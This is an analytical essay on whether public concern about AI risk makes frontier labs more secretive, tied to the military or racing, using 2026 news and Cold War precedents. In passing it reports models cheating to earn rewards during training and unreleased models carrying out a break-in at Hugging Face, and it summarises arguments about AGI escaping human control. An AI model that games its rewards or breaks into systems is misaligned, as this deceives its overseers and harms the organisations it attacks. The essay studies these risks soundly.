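# How public concern about AI risk affects secrecy, military control and racing among AI developers

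## The question and the terms it depends on

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and for years people inside and outside those companies have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Most of these people hope their warnings will make the companies more careful. Critics think the warnings have made them less careful, and others think they have had very little effect.

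All three camps could cite the events of late November 2026 in their support. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released to the public. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how far AI may get ahead of the people who use it.

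The restraint view holds that concern about AI makes developers slower and more careful. On this view, the week went roughly as it should. Worried staff spoke up, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The backfire view holds that alarm about AI risk makes developers more secretive, ties them more closely to the state or the military, and speeds them up. A supporter of this view could point out that one remedy debated inside the labs was to keep the strongest models in-house, and that Amodei called for a slower pace while insisting that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first.

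On the competition-first view, money and rivalry between states set the pace of AI development, and public concern changes it little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applied this view to Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September. He described a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic winning. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical developer's blog Tech Trenches, made a similar point about the second essay. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before that essay appeared, and it had kept releasing new products throughout.

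All three readings fit the facts, partly because the words in the dispute cover several different things. Concern, for example, is wider than alarm. Alarm is publicly stated fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, while concern also includes what founders, staff and officials worry about in private. The gap between the two may be large. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. People outside the companies are concerned too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction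 or something comparably permanent.

### From training to public release

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each model goes through several stages at the lab, and public concern can affect one stage without affecting the others.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the core of training as a simple process in which the system learns to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Labs call this pretraining. He says the many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which a model works by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. Mills says reinforcement learning has contributed to the recent rapid gains but also causes trouble, because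 more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating.

Internal deployment means that a lab uses a model without releasing it, for work that includes AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, which speeds up that development. Restricted release gives a model only to selected customers, partners or agencies. Public release lets anyone use it through an online service or, for some models, download and alter it.

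A lab can therefore withhold a model from the public without slowing down. If it cancels a release but keeps using the model to build the next one, it loses revenue but perhaps no speed. The model can also still be dangerous. Unreleased models carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI software, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For this reason, Amodei's proposals also cover training and internal deployment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes. A law that covered only release would not apply to the most powerful models while their owners kept them internal. A cancelled release can correctly be counted as both caution and secrecy, which makes the debate harder to assess.

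### Four things called secrecy

People who accuse the labs of secrecy may have any of four things in mind, and the case for each differs.

Unpublished research methods are the techniques a lab uses to train its models. Amodei wants strong security around what he calls "algorithmic secrets" (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). But his strategy for Anthropic depends on publishing some methods, because other companies can copy a safety technique only if they can read about it.

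Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Withholding the weights is therefore a security measure as well as a commercial one, and a lab can do so while still telling the public much about what the model does.

Undisclosed capabilities raise a different problem, because outsiders end up debating weaker models than the ones companies have. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. The public learns about such models mostly when the companies choose to disclose them. For instance, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

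Undisclosed incidents are cases in which a model did harm or got around its restrictions and the lab didn't report it. They are the hardest to study because outsiders can count only the incidents that labs disclose, and a rise in disclosures could mean more accidents or more candour. When Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident was behind Anthropic's delay, most of his readers had no way to check.

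Concern can push these four in different directions at the same time. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text (roughly, the number of equally likely continuations it is choosing among, so lower is better). He granted that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Here concern led to openness about capabilities, in the same month that Anthropic was tightening security around its weights. So the question of whether alarm makes labs secretive probably has no single answer.

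The categories overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are getting less than that, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. If he is right, secrecy about methods can also hide capabilities and incidents from the people whose job is to look for them.

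### Military use and state control

Militarisation is the use of frontier models by armed forces and intelligence agencies, or the steering of model development toward military ends. State control is government power over what a lab trains or releases, ranging from screening before release to public ownership. Either can exist without the other, since an army can buy access to a model without gaining any say over how the lab trains the next one, and a regulator can block a release for non-military reasons. Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to stop unsafe training or releases, which would be civilian state control.

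Alarm sometimes leads directly to demands for state control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He notes that talk of nationalisation followed the debut of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

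The sequence Thierer describes is suggestive because it is what we would expect if the backfire view were right. But he also lists job protection and wealth sharing among the usual arguments for central control, and neither depends on fear of a catastrophe. If the US government took shares in OpenAI for the dividends, that would be state control, but it would be poor evidence about the effects of alarm.

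### How concern reaches a lab

A founder's concern has the earliest effect, before the company exists. Amodei writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, was working on AI's risks by 2016, and was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field. He decided that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that reasoning led to the founding of Anthropic. Someone else with the same worry might have chosen a different career. A founder's concern can therefore make a lab more careful while also increasing the number of labs.

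Staff have a different kind of influence over labs, because labs compete to hire them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", though he is not a neutral witness. thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects some distortion, because a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise Anthropic's practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. Staff can also resign or talk to reporters. Coxon's resignation post drew 172 million views, bringing one employee's concern to the public. But executives make the decisions, and people who spoke to Mills feared that they would choose profit over safety.

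Voters don't decide whether a lab trains a model, so they can influence labs only indirectly, through the representatives they elect and, more weakly, through what they buy. The policies politicians pursue in response may differ a good deal from what worried voters wanted. For example, a voter who fears losing control of AI may get a politician who wants a safety law, or one who wants the country to win the AI race.

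Officials act through law, contracts, export controls and public pressure, and they have their own concerns, including national security. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while the White House settled for a voluntary accord in September. Lawmaking has been slow so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

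### Fear of the technology and fear of a rival

People who consider AI dangerous want different things depending on what they fear. Some fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic whoever builds it. If any developer might lose control of it, being ahead offers no protection, so the sensible hope is that everyone slows down or stops. Others fear mainly that the wrong party, whether a foreign government or a less scrupulous company, will get it first. On that view, falling behind is dangerous, and slowing down while others don't increases the danger.

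One person can hold both fears. Amodei is convinced that development must slow enough to be safe, and he rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Asking what someone would want if every rival agreed to stop helps distinguish the two fears. Someone who fears the technology should welcome that agreement, while someone who fears only the rival would no longer need to hurry but would have no particular reason to stop. thezvi wants Amodei to answer roughly this question by saying whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would still decline. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a halt, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply.

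The fears also reinforce each other. The more dangerous people think a technology is, the more they care who has it, so a warning about AI may make its audience more worried about China. The backfire view depends on this step. So does what writers on risk call an attention hazard, the danger that a hostile or ambitious actor will learn from a warning which technology is worth pursuing. But fear of a rival does not have to make a country rush its own development. Amodei asks Congress for tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach China, as The National reported, and argues that these would let the United States regulate its own labs without losing its lead.

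A race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which each developer gives up some safety or time because it expects a rival to finish first. A company that hurries only because customers are paying is not racing in this sense. Altman and Brockman describe something close to a race when they complain of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards. Race rhetoric is talk of a race used as a reason to build faster or regulate less, and it can spread whether or not the rival is racing.

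People can disagree about whether a given lab is racing. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the field. To thezvi, this concession shows that Anthropic is racing, because its pursuit of the lead induces everyone else to race too.

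### Why cause is hard to establish

Any claim that concern caused a delay, secrecy or a race depends on what would have happened without the concern (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe directly. If there were a hundred frontier labs, a researcher might compare the worried ones with the rest, but there are only a handful, and they watch each other constantly. If Anthropic's practices change how OpenAI recruits, as Amodei believes such practices do, then a researcher can't treat OpenAI as unaffected by them.

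The labs' motives are also mixed. Alexander lists the cynical explanations for their warnings, which are that the labs want to advertise the product, distract from present harms, or prepare the ground for regulatory capture, in which big firms obtain rules that small ones can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei's plan of regulatory capture. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had earlier told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's suggestion of a global mechanism for slowing AI was a genuine call to slow down. Alexander replies that the leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies. This is decent evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't establish what drove any particular decision. Sincerity also doesn't determine a warning's effect, since even a cynical warning may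 slow the whole industry if Congress acts on it.

Concern and competition have risen together because more capable models both frighten researchers and attract capital. When Amodei published his first pacing essay in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, by Karpf's account, boasting of a $30 trillion market. That the two rose together doesn't show whether concern drives the race or the race drives concern.

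Small episodes have the same problem. Anthropic's shares were trading about 8% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliged index funds to buy it. The rise may not mean that investors saw no cost in the delay.

Better evidence would come from acts that require a lab to give something up, that outsiders can date, and that a firm with no fear of catastrophe would not have taken. Anthropic's delay passes part of this test. The company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that there was some delay. The stated purpose was to better protect the model's weights from theft. A company that feared its own model would want that protection, but so would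 one that only wanted to keep its most valuable property from competitors.

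## The case that alarm backfires

The backfire view covers at least four claims. Warnings may advertise AI to people who want power, or persuade worried people to build it themselves. They may also lead to bans that push research into secret projects, or give governments a reason to seize the labs. Someone can accept one claim and reject the rest, and the claims don't all imply the same course of action. A campaigner who fears advertising AI to dictators might speak more quietly, while one who fears secret projects would want more openness.

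### Advertising the technology's power

Warnings that AI could destroy civilisation usually imply that it will be extraordinarily powerful. A listener can believe in that power and discount the danger. A head of state who hears that advanced AI could decide wars may conclude that his country needs it, and a billionaire may see the best investment of his life. Once they start spending, their rivals notice and start spending too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for this kind of risk, which can arise even if the idea was never secret.

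*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of arguments against worrying about AI, notes that a winner-takes-all race makes a "supposedly dangerous technology seem desirable". It adds that the rush to win could be fatal before anyone enjoys the benefits, and considers this a greater danger than finishing second. The desire comes from the prize for winning. A warning that AI will give its owner decisive power over everyone else offers such a prize to people who believe it, unlike a warning that nobody, including the builders, will be able to control advanced AI. Many warnings combine both claims, and the speaker has little control over which one the audience remembers.

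This mechanism also depends on warnings reaching people who wouldn't otherwise have noticed AI's potential, so any harm from the added attention probably came mostly in the early years. In 2010 few people outside a small circle thought seriously about human-level AI, and an investor could plausibly have first heard of it from a warning. By 2026 anyone could try a capable model for free, and companies were promoting their models every week, so officials probably didn't need safety researchers to tell them that AI was powerful.

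### Building it first

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that people who study AI risk might well join a race, even though they tend to worry about races more than almost anyone else. In his scenario, well-meaning people become convinced that a careless or malicious opponent has a real chance (anything above 10%) of reaching human-level AI first, so a sprint seems like the responsible choice. By a sprint he means a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whose funding peaked at 0.4% of US GDP in a single year, a share equal to about $84 billion when he wrote. He thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one.

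Each step towards the sprint is reasonable on its own. The technology is dangerous, so it matters who builds it. A group that believes it is more careful than the people now building it concludes that it would be better to get there first. The other side can reason the same way, so two groups that both want to be careful, but consider each other reckless, can end up in a race neither wanted. If the other side isn't racing at all, the sprint needlessly speeds up a dangerous technology.

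*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives roughly this account of both labs' founding: developers who feared what companies like Google and Meta would do started them, then succumbed to the same market incentives.

Pre-emption can happen without public alarm. A founder who worries only in private can still decide to build first. So even if pre-emption has done a great deal of harm, asking campaigners to be quieter would do little to prevent it.

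### Driving research out of sight

The argument that fear will push AI research underground predates today's frontier labs, and it developed alongside a dispute about whether the fear was justified. In October 2010 the AI developer Ben Goertzel criticised the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that had been warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human mind can. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that the institute's position went well beyond saying that AGI has risks and might threaten human existence. He complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for the stronger position anywhere, so he wrote one himself.

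His version has two steps. First, an advanced AGI built without a design that is provably "Friendly", or good for humans, will probably gain power very fast. Second, it will then probably become a superhuman mind, and it probably won't keep humans happy or even alive, because the vast majority of possible minds don't fit with complex and fragile human values. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

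Someone who does accept them will see every AGI project without a safety proof as a threat to everyone alive, and will find it reasonable to stop those projects by social pressure or by law. To anyone who agrees with Goertzel, the same measures will look like an obstruction. This disagreement affects how well a ban would work. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey for the same institute under its new name, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) warned that regulation may fail if developers follow only the letter of the law while privately considering the fears overblown. They concluded that convincing governments might not be enough, because the much larger group of people working in the field would have to be convinced too.

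Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also reports the argument that limits on AGI research might give other countries a reason to develop it faster, because the first country to succeed could gain an immense economic and military advantage. It attributes this argument to several writers, including the law professor John McGinnis and the economist James Miller. Both also held that AGI would be far easier to hide than a nuclear programme, which needs a lot of infrastructure. Miller concluded that most nations might break a treaty even though all of them would be better off if everyone kept it, because each could cheat undetected and would expect the others to do so. He thought companies would reason similarly, each taking a risk because somebody else would take it otherwise.

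Sotala and Yampolskiy still generally favoured regulation, though they were unsure how to do it. They pointed out that governments have brought many technologies under international rules, and they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. The proposals they reviewed included boards that could supervise AGI research, limit its funding or ban it.

The assumption that AGI would be easy to hide no longer looks right, at least for the most capable systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspected that cutting-edge research would need investments large enough for others to detect, and training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips. A government could still do secret work inside a building that everyone knows about. But a ban would be more likely to move frontier research into a state programme than into small hidden projects, since few others could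 afford it and keep it quiet. The case that stigma alone would have this effect is weaker, because a researcher whose colleagues disapprove of his work can usually find another company to employ him without turning to the military.

### Inviting a takeover

No government lets private companies own nuclear weapons. If the head of an AI lab compares his product to one, people who believe him may reasonably ask why his company should be allowed to own it. Ackerman, who calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, makes this argument. Opponents of public ownership use the same argument to warn the labs.

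After Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the large AI companies, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, blamed the labs' leaders for their predicament. In a post on 5 June 2026, he wrote that he was no fan of socialism or arbitrary confiscation but could see why the idea resonated, including with many on the right. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had begun to retreat from their predictions of massive job losses, but "the damage to public trust is done" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Leopard Is Eating David Sacks's Face*, 2026). He said he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax".

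Sacks doesn't share the fears. In September he told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the mood was "becoming a panic". His claim is about the political effect of frightening people, so it could be right even if the fears are groundless. But the warnings he cites in that passage are about jobs. A voter who expects to lose her job to AI may want a share of the profits without having thought about human extinction, and fear of losing a job is not the cause the backfire view depends on.

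Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, made a similar prediction the same week. He had been telling other technology executives for six months that the government would nationalise them. Fortune (2026) interpreted this partly as a complaint about companies that blame layoffs on AI to lift their share price, which is again more about jobs than catastrophe. People who aren't afraid of AI at all can also favour public stakes for financial reasons. According to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), President Trump hinted that he favoured such stakes.

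In an R Street Institute essay published three days after Sacks's post, Thierer argues that both hard and soft nationalisation rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Officials would then have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects them to choose worse than a market would. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

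The renewed talk of nationalisation after Anthropic's warning about Mythos fits the backfire view, but Thierer's opening claim fits it less well. He writes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control, especially in information and communications. If so, AI would have attracted such calls even if nobody at Anthropic had said anything frightening, though the warnings may have made them come sooner or become more extreme.

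Governments can also ignore warnings for years. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of position to a new frontier model. On that account, officials responded to the technology's capabilities after long dismissing warnings about it. But the effect of a model's capabilities is hard to separate from the effect of warnings when the company that builds the model also announces that it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

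Talk of a race can also lead to state control. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that race rhetoric encourages American companies to stay ahead but also ties AI to national security, which encourages the government to review and license what they build. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects any complete takeover of the labs to depend on how governments perceive the risks and on major advances in the technology. A government's perception of risk includes fear of what a rival might do with AI as well as fear of AI itself.

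### The atomic bomb

Supporters of the backfire view often cite precedents from the nuclear age. Belfield recounts two in detail, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years. By 1939 German scientists had split the uranium atom, and Szilard and other European refugees feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. That August, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and serious funding followed.

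Germany stopped pursuing a bomb in June 1942. Its physicists expected one to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its weapons factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the lead scientist, also couldn't guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans didn't know that Germany had stopped, and they kept going. When the first chain reaction ran in Chicago that December, Szilard told Enrico Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in human history. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned for the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki a few weeks later. Einstein came to regard his part as the greatest mistake of his life.

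Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the US government would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. He speculates that a bomb developed after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been easier to place under international control.

This is a good but imperfect precedent for building first out of fear. Roosevelt gave his approval more than two years after the letter, and a 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible probably did more to persuade Washington. Nobody in 1939 could have known what Hitler would decide in 1942, and given what a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have meant, even a modest chance of one may have justified the effort. Continuing after late 1944 is harder to defend, because Allied intelligence had found that there was no German bomb to beat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone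 else kept working on it.

The letter was also private, and Szilard had avoided publicity for years, so his story doesn't show that public alarm backfires. And he feared a rival having the bomb more than the bomb itself, which makes him a poor comparison for someone who thinks no one could control AI.

The biggest difference between the atomic bomb and AI is commercial demand. Only governments wanted atomic bombs, so without frightened scientists the work might well have waited. Businesses and consumers would pay for AI even if nobody had ever worried about it. AI companies also know more about their competitors than Szilard knew about Germany, because they can try a rival's new model on the day it comes out. They know less about one another's unreleased models, and less still about secret government projects, so a mistake like Szilard's seems most likely there.

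Keeping quiet also risked alerting rivals. During the war, American and British physicists stopped publishing their work on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for discussion of it in Western journals and found none. He inferred that the Americans had a secret programme and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. His letter wasn't the only cause of the Soviet effort, as Soviet spies had already reported on the British work.

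Flyorov's story counts against secrecy, one of the remedies that people might draw from the backfire view. If prominent AI researchers suddenly stopped talking about what their systems could do, a foreign intelligence service might learn something from the silence. It would probably learn less than Flyorov did in 1942, because fission was a small field in which the missing papers stood out, while AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons.

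### The missile gap

Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy in 1944. In the summer of 1958 he went to work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and found his colleagues obsessed with the prospect that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and another young analyst didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield sees a strong resemblance between the RAND analysts and the people who work on AI risk, some of whom also don't take pensions.

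The fear had official support. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November, a US government study, the Gaither Report, warned of a missile gap. The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets could have several hundred missiles as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. With that many, they could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and prevented any retaliation.

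A new intelligence estimate in June 1961 found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". To Ellsberg, the number mattered mainly for what it implied about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that a government bent on world conquest would have built the missiles during the only years when they could have given it a decisive advantage, but the Soviets had chosen not to.

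Belfield judges that the mistake brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years. It may also have made the following months more dangerous. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, a US official announced that the government knew there was no missile gap. A Soviet party congress was under way at the time. The Soviet Union then carried out two nuclear tests, one of them the largest man-made explosion in history. Belfield suggests that the episode contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

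The dates suggest that fear only partly explains the American missile programme. The United States attempted an intercontinental missile test in June 1957, months before Sputnik or the Gaither Report, so the scare could have accelerated the programme but not started it. Belfield's figure of five years is also an informed guess, based on when the Soviets began building up their own forces. He acknowledges that intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. The Americans expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets did it in four years, with a great deal of help from espionage.

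Even so, the missile gap may be a better guide to AI than the Manhattan Project. Intelligent and conscientious people helped speed up an arms race because they trusted secret evidence that almost nobody else could check. A lab or an agency that says it has classified proof of a Chinese lead would put its listeners in the same position. But the Americans feared a rival's arsenal, and nobody at RAND thought the missiles might act on their own. The case therefore shows how fear of an opponent can spread through a community of experts, but not that fear of a technology has the same effect.

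### Biological weapons

Distrust between the parties to a ban can lead to secret work even if the ban itself scares no one. The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed an international convention against them. Partly because the Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat and believed them to be ahead in genetics, they secretly ran what Belfield calls the largest bioweapons programme in history.

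This is close to what Miller feared for AGI, a treaty that one side breaks because it expects the other to break it too. But it is at best a partial example of a ban driving research underground, because a state that wanted these weapons would have had reason to hide them anyway. The convention also had no inspection system, so the Soviets had little chance of learning that their assumption was wrong. An AI treaty that allowed inspectors into large data centres would be easier to verify, because a data centre is much harder to disguise than a germ laboratory.

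The clearest example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. No one has such direct testimony in the cases of Szilard and Ellsberg.

However, this is one man's account of his own motives, and nobody has shown that al-Qaeda ever produced a usable biological weapon. The warnings also attracted him because they made the weapons sound cheap, whereas almost nobody who reads a warning about frontier AI could afford to train a frontier model. A closer parallel would be a public warning that criminals could use an existing model for a specific attack. Such a warning might well give someone the idea, so it would be sensible to leave out the details.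 That is a much narrower reason for silence than people who argue that alarm backfires usually give.

### Awareness of risk and awareness of power

Defenders of public warnings reply that they are trying to spread awareness of AI's risks, not of its power. They also question the assumption that a frightened leader will race, since a leader who understands that AI could get out of control might just as easily seek an agreement. They add that warnings have a fairly clear benefit in drawing people into safety research, while the harm is speculative.

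The early literature on AI risk was divided on how leaders would react. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Carl Shulman suggested AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual, while Mark Gubrud thought automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. The missile gap gives some support to both views. The scare added to the arms race, but the founding books of arms control theory appeared in the same years, several of them in 1961. Participants in a joint Harvard and MIT seminar on arms control later served in government and contributed to the first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972. That was more than a decade later, and after the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

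A critic could accept the benefit for research but argue that people who worry about AI should warn only AI researchers. This would avoid giving ideas to dictators and give politicians less of an excuse to take over the labs. But researchers can respond to a warning by starting a lab to build AI first, which few voters can do. If pre-emption is the most harmful of the four mechanisms, quietly warning researchers could therefore be worse than a public campaign aimed at voters.

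Waiting until the danger is obvious is also risky. Goertzel himself suggested, in later work that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, that governments might not regulate AGI until they had seen an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made its possibility plain to everyone. But full human-level AGI might follow soon afterwards, and a treaty would take much longer to negotiate. That possibility is a reason to start warning people early, even if the warnings attract some of the wrong people.

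The distinction between risk and power is sound in principle, but it probably offers less protection than the defenders hope. A leader can accept everything a campaigner says about the danger and still believe that his own engineers would manage it better than his rival's, which gives him a reason to hurry. Evidence that nobody can control the technology, or that the rival has stopped, might change his mind. Belief in the missile gap ended only when the Americans got a better count of Soviet missiles. Shulman proposed that AI systems might one day serve as inspectors that report only treaty violations, so that states could check on one another without giving up their secrets. Until something like that exists, even a leader who wants to stop will have to guess whether his rival has stopped.

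## The opposing cases: that concern restrains developers, and that it changes little

The backfire view holds only if fear makes people hurry. Supporters of the restraint view think fear is more likely to make people hesitate. Supporters of the competition-first view reply that a lab that hesitates loses its customers to one that doesn't.

### How worry could slow a lab

A lab whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, hostile new laws and lost customers. Its rivals can expect some of the same, since few voters will care which company trained the model. So even a selfish executive who takes the danger seriously has a reason to test for longer. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* that people should judge AI the way they judge airlines, by whether the planes run on time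 and don't crash.

Aviation also provides a counterexample. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Few companies knew more than Boeing about the consequences of a crash. It took the risk anyway, perhaps because it was already losing orders to Airbus, while a crash was only a possibility.

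Fear of accidents may restrain developers more after the first accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some training because of it. Altman had been writing about AI as a threat to human existence since 2015. If it took a break-in to make him feel the danger, a decade of warnings may have restrained developers less than the restraint view requires.

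Staff can also slow a lab by refusing work, leaving or speaking out. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their employees' fears in November. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both statements describe only what might happen, but it is hard to imagine a company making them if its employees weren't worried.

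When the most worried researchers resign to apply this pressure, they may draw attention to the danger but also make the lab a little less careful, because less worried researchers make the next decision. Speaking out while staying at the lab avoids that problem. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly echoed his warning that AI could kill everyone.

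Customers and investors might reward care too. A bank that builds its services on a model doesn't want the model breaking into other companies' servers. The analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". But an investor who can't inspect a lab's precautions is paying for the lab's reputation rather than for safety itself, and the lab may be able to protect that reputation for less money by publishing an eloquent essay than by delaying a model.

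### A race that the winner can lose

All of this could happen inside a single company, but a more ambitious claim is that rivals who know they share a danger can agree to slow down together. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, set out the reasoning in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME.

In a classic arms race, two countries buy weapons and neither gains on the other, but a country that stops alone will lose. The race is wasteful, but either side could in principle win. Grace argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A lab that rushes and builds something it can't control gains nothing by finishing first, so rushing can be a losing strategy.

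She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

Whether he should sprint depends on numbers the story doesn't give. Suppose Bob is already running, with a 20% chance of breaking the ice, and a second runner would raise that to 40%. If he walks, he has an 80% chance of reaching the shore, always behind Bob. If he runs, he has a 60% chance, and half the times he makes it, he arrives first. If drowning is worth nothing, walking is better as long as second place is worth more than 60% of first place. So he should walk if there is plenty of treasure for everyone, and run if Bob would keep all of it.

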